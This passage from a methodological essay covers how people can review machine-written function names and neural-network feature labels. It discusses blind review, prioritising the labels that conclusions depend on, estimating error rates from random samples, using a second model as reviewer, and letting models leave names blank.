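The best attempts by these agents contained no renaming, although the bridge offered tools for it. The agents read most functions once and kept their conclusions in the conversation, while the best human analysts constantly went back to functions. On the server, 8% of views in a typical agent session were repeats, compared with 86% in a typical human session. Anyone who wants annotations from such an agent has to ask for them. Asking the agent to reopen each function before naming it is also sensible, because it may otherwise base the name on an early impression.

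### Missing evidence on feature labels

There seems to be no comparable study of people who use feature labels in their work. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), a survey, reports that human evaluation is less common in this field than in related areas of language research, and that evaluators most often rate whether a description fits a component's top-activating examples. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) argues that such ratings measure only recall, so they cannot reveal when a label is too broad. The ratings also cannot show what happens when someone relies on the label to do a job.

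The study closest to testing whether people trust machine-written labels too much is *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026). Five PhD students spent half an hour exploring features from a model that sorts news articles by topic. The tool showed them passages and statistics but no written labels, so the study cannot answer that question.

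In the paper, people who had to judge a feature themselves wanted whole articles, because a short excerpt can leave out the words that made the feature active. When they copied an excerpt into the test box, its activations did not always match the original. The paper also shows why a reviewer needs to see weak activations. One feature activates most strongly on mentions of the Space Shuttle, but it also activates weakly on "shuttled" in a story unrelated to space.

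People who read feature labels skip the evidence just as people who read function names do, so they are likely to over-rely on the labels in the same way, though this is still a guess.

### Choosing what to review first

Telling people that a model wrote something is not enough to make them review it well. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) used eye tracking to study how programmers reviewed source code changes. They spent longer on changes labelled as written by a language model, but many did not review those changes any differently. The paper criticises company policies that require extra care without specifying what the reviewer should do. The rest of this section proposes a procedure intended to be more specific.

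An agent's proposed names should be reviewed before they enter the database that people rely on. An agent that names a whole program can write to a working copy, from which only reviewed names are copied into the analyst's main database. Each proposal should include the evidence for the name and the most plausible alternative explanation.

Time limits how much anyone can review. Experts in the study by Basque and colleagues averaged about two and a half minutes per function. At that pace, reviewing 5,000 functions would take about 208 hours, or more than five 40-hour weeks.

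It makes sense to start with the conclusions and check the labels they depend on first. Suppose a report on a piece of malware contains the sentence "The program sends a list of the user's documents to this server." That sentence depends on the names of three functions: the one that builds the list, the one that sends it and the one that decodes the server's address. A reviewer should check all three names with the tests for a single name. The name of a memory-allocation routine can wait, because the sentence doesn't depend on it. If the provenance record lists the names that the model read while naming those three functions, the reviewer should check those early too.

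Functions with many callers come next, since a wrong name there appears in the most places. In work on neural networks, the first group is the features in a published circuit and any feature someone intends to use to steer or monitor a model.

### Forming a view before seeing the label

For labels in the first group, the reviewer should open the function with machine-written names switched off and write their own name or one-line description before looking at the model's label. If the two agree in meaning, two separate readings support the name. If they differ, the reviewer looks for an input or a constant that would decide between them.

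Hiding the label forces the reviewer to look at how the code uses its arguments, as the successful participants did in the experiment by Yang and colleagues. It also makes the reviewer commit to an explanation, as naming a function by hand does.

Blind review takes longer than reading a suggestion and agreeing with it, but a reviewer needs a reading of the function that the model has not influenced. People who read a model's summary and then chose their own name did tend to get good results. However, they were exploring an unfamiliar program rather than reviewing labels, and a quick summary can save an explorer a lot of reading. Someone who used the summary to explore a function can ask a colleague to do the blind review.

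The procedure is slightly different for a feature of a neural network. The reviewer reads passages from the whole range of activations, along with similar passages on which the feature is inactive, and writes a label before seeing the model's label or its score. If the two labels differ, testing the feature on new passages that fit only one of them can show which is more accurate.

Asking the model whether it is sure does not replace checking the label. Programmers in *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) complained that coding agents write with complete confidence but may reverse their position as soon as someone challenges them. Such a reversal is weak evidence about the code.

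### Estimating the errors in the rest

Most names will never get this treatment. A random sample can show how many of them are wrong. Suppose 5,000 names remain, and a reviewer checks 100 chosen at random and finds 8 wrong. The best estimate is that 8% of all the names are wrong, or 400. Another sample of 100 could easily have contained 5 or 12, so the estimate needs a range. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate one, where p is the share found wrong, n is the size of the sample and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

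```
centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)                              = 0.096
margin = z · sqrt( p(1 - p)/n + z²/4n² ) / (1 + z²/n)          = 0.054
```

The interval runs from about 4% to 15%, or between 205 and 750 wrong names. Reviewing the sample takes a little over four hours at two and a half minutes per name. A sample four times as large with the same share of errors would narrow the range to between about 290 and 550.

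Even if the reviewer found no mistakes in a sample of 100 names, up to 3.7% of all 5,000 names, or 185, could still be wrong.

Correcting the 8 wrong names in the sample leaves about 392 wrong names in the rest of the batch. The sample is therefore mainly useful for estimating the error rate and deciding what to do with the rest. An error rate of 8% may be acceptable if people use the names to find their way around the binary and check any that matter. It is too high if a script will count all functions with "encrypt" in their names and report the total.

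Dividing the functions into groups can show where the mistakes are. Suppose half of the 5,000 functions contain readable text or calls to named library functions, and half contain neither. The reviewer checks 50 from each group and finds 1 wrong name in the first and 7 in the second. The estimated total is still 400 wrong names, but 350 of them are in the second group. The reviewer should check more of that group, or the agent should try those functions again with more evidence.

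The reviewer should check the sampled names blind as well. Otherwise a plausible wrong name may pass, making the estimated error rate too low. It also helps to decide in advance whether a vague but true name counts as wrong, and to have two people check some of the same names. If they often disagree, the interval is too narrow, because it accounts for sampling error but not for uncertainty about which names are right.

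### A second model as reviewer

A second model can read all 5,000 names in far less time than a person. Suppose that 400 are wrong, and that the reviewing model flags 70% of the wrong names and 5% of the right ones:

| | All names | Flagged | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 400 | 280 | 120 |
| Right | 4,600 | 230 | 4,370 |
| Total | 5,000 | 510 | 4,490 |

Among the accepted names, the share that are wrong falls from 8% to 2.7%. A person could review the 510 flagged names in about 21 hours. More than half of them would be wrong, so this would find many more errors per hour than checking names at random.

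The useful measures of the reviewing model are the share of wrong names it catches and the share of right names it flags. Its overall accuracy would be misleading. In this example it judges 4,650 of the 5,000 names correctly, or 93%, but a reviewer that accepted every name would judge 92% correctly.

Measuring both figures requires names already known to be right or wrong. The sample of 100 contains only 8 wrong names, which is too few. If the model caught 6 of them, its true catch rate could be anywhere from about 41% to 93%. Programs compiled from known source code provide more cases. Swapping the names of some functions also creates errors to test on, but a swapped name is usually easier to spot than a plausible mistake.

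Doria and colleagues offer a good example of this kind of check. They had GPT-5.1 mark 630 model-written explanations, making 4,410 yes-or-no decisions. They first compared its marks with experts' marks on the 96 human-written explanations. Three people then independently judged 200 of its decisions, chosen to include yes and no answers and both high and low confidence. GPT-5.1 agreed with their consensus 94.5% of the time. However, it had a list of specific facts to look for. A model that reviews function names will probably do worse because it has no such list.

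A carefully measured catch rate can still be too optimistic if the reviewer tends to make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the names. A wrong type or false error message will mislead both models if they read the same pseudocode. They have also learned from much of the same public code, so they may make the same assumptions about what a certain kind of loop usually does. Koller and Schmidt found that their seven models agreed about which functions were hard to name, which suggests that different models make mistakes on similar functions.

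Suppose half of the 400 wrong names come from misleading evidence of this kind, and the reviewer catches only 20% of those. It still catches 70% of the others. Then 160 wrong names of the first kind remain and 60 of the second:

```
accepted and wrong = 200 · 0.80 + 200 · 0.30 = 220
share wrong        = 220 / (4370 + 220)      = 4.8%
```

That is nearly twice as many wrong names as in the first calculation. A third model may not help much. If it also caught 70% of wrong names and its mistakes were independent of the others', it would reduce the 120 wrong names to 36. If it tended to miss the same wrong names as the second model, nearly all 120 would remain, and it could still flag more of the right names.

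The reviewing model should therefore work from different evidence than the naming model where possible. It can read the output of another decompiler, or the disassembly, with all machine-written names removed. It should also name the function before it sees the proposed name, as a human reviewer would. Using a model from a different developer may reduce the overlap further, but the two models' training data will still have much in common. Running the function is better still, because the result does not depend on either model's predictions.

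A random sample of the accepted names should follow. It measures the errors that remain, including those that both models missed.

### Leaving a place unnamed

A reviewer has less to do if the model leaves functions unnamed when it cannot identify what they do. A placeholder is often better for readers than a wrong name. In the question about the tree function, people who saw the placeholders `a2` and `a3` had to read the code, and nearly all of them answered correctly.

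A model's guess rate is how often it guesses, rather than declining, on questions it can't answer correctly. A model with a lower guess rate can still give more wrong answers if it knows less. For example, a model that knows 90% of the answers and guesses on half of the rest is wrong on 5% of the questions, while one that knows 50% and guesses on only 11% of the rest is wrong on 5.5%. A model may also guess at a different rate when naming functions than when answering general questions, so anyone choosing a model to annotate binaries should measure its guess rate on programs with known source.

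Letting the model decline to name some functions lowers the error rate only if the names it withholds are wrong more often than the rest. Suppose it would name 400 of 5,000 functions wrongly, and it leaves 1,000 unnamed, including 300 of those 400. Then 100 of the remaining 4,000 names are wrong, or 2.5%, but the analyst also loses 700 correct names. If the model had picked the 1,000 at random, about 8% of the remaining names would still be wrong. The analyst can test how well the model chooses by having it name every function in a program with known source and also mark the ones it would have left unnamed.

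A model's stated confidence may help reviewers decide which labels to accept, but only after it has been tested against known answers. Participants in *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* complained that agents present high-confidence and low-confidence code in the same way, so reviewers have to check everything with equal care. In Koller and Schmidt's tests, confidence did not help to pick the best of three names. Doria and colleagues had more success with their marking model, using explanations with known marks to find a confidence level above which 96% of the model's positive marks were correct.

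Some cases do not need the model's judgement. In that study, 17 of the agents' attempts scored zero, and in 12 of those the agent made at most two useful tool calls before writing a full explanation. A script can catch this by checking the log and rejecting any name for a function the agent never opened. It can also reject any name given without evidence.

The prompt should let the model leave a function's name blank and comment on what is still unclear. A neural network feature can also be left unlabelled, with a note such as "no consistent pattern in 50 passages from across the activation range". The next person then knows that someone has looked and can start with a different experiment.
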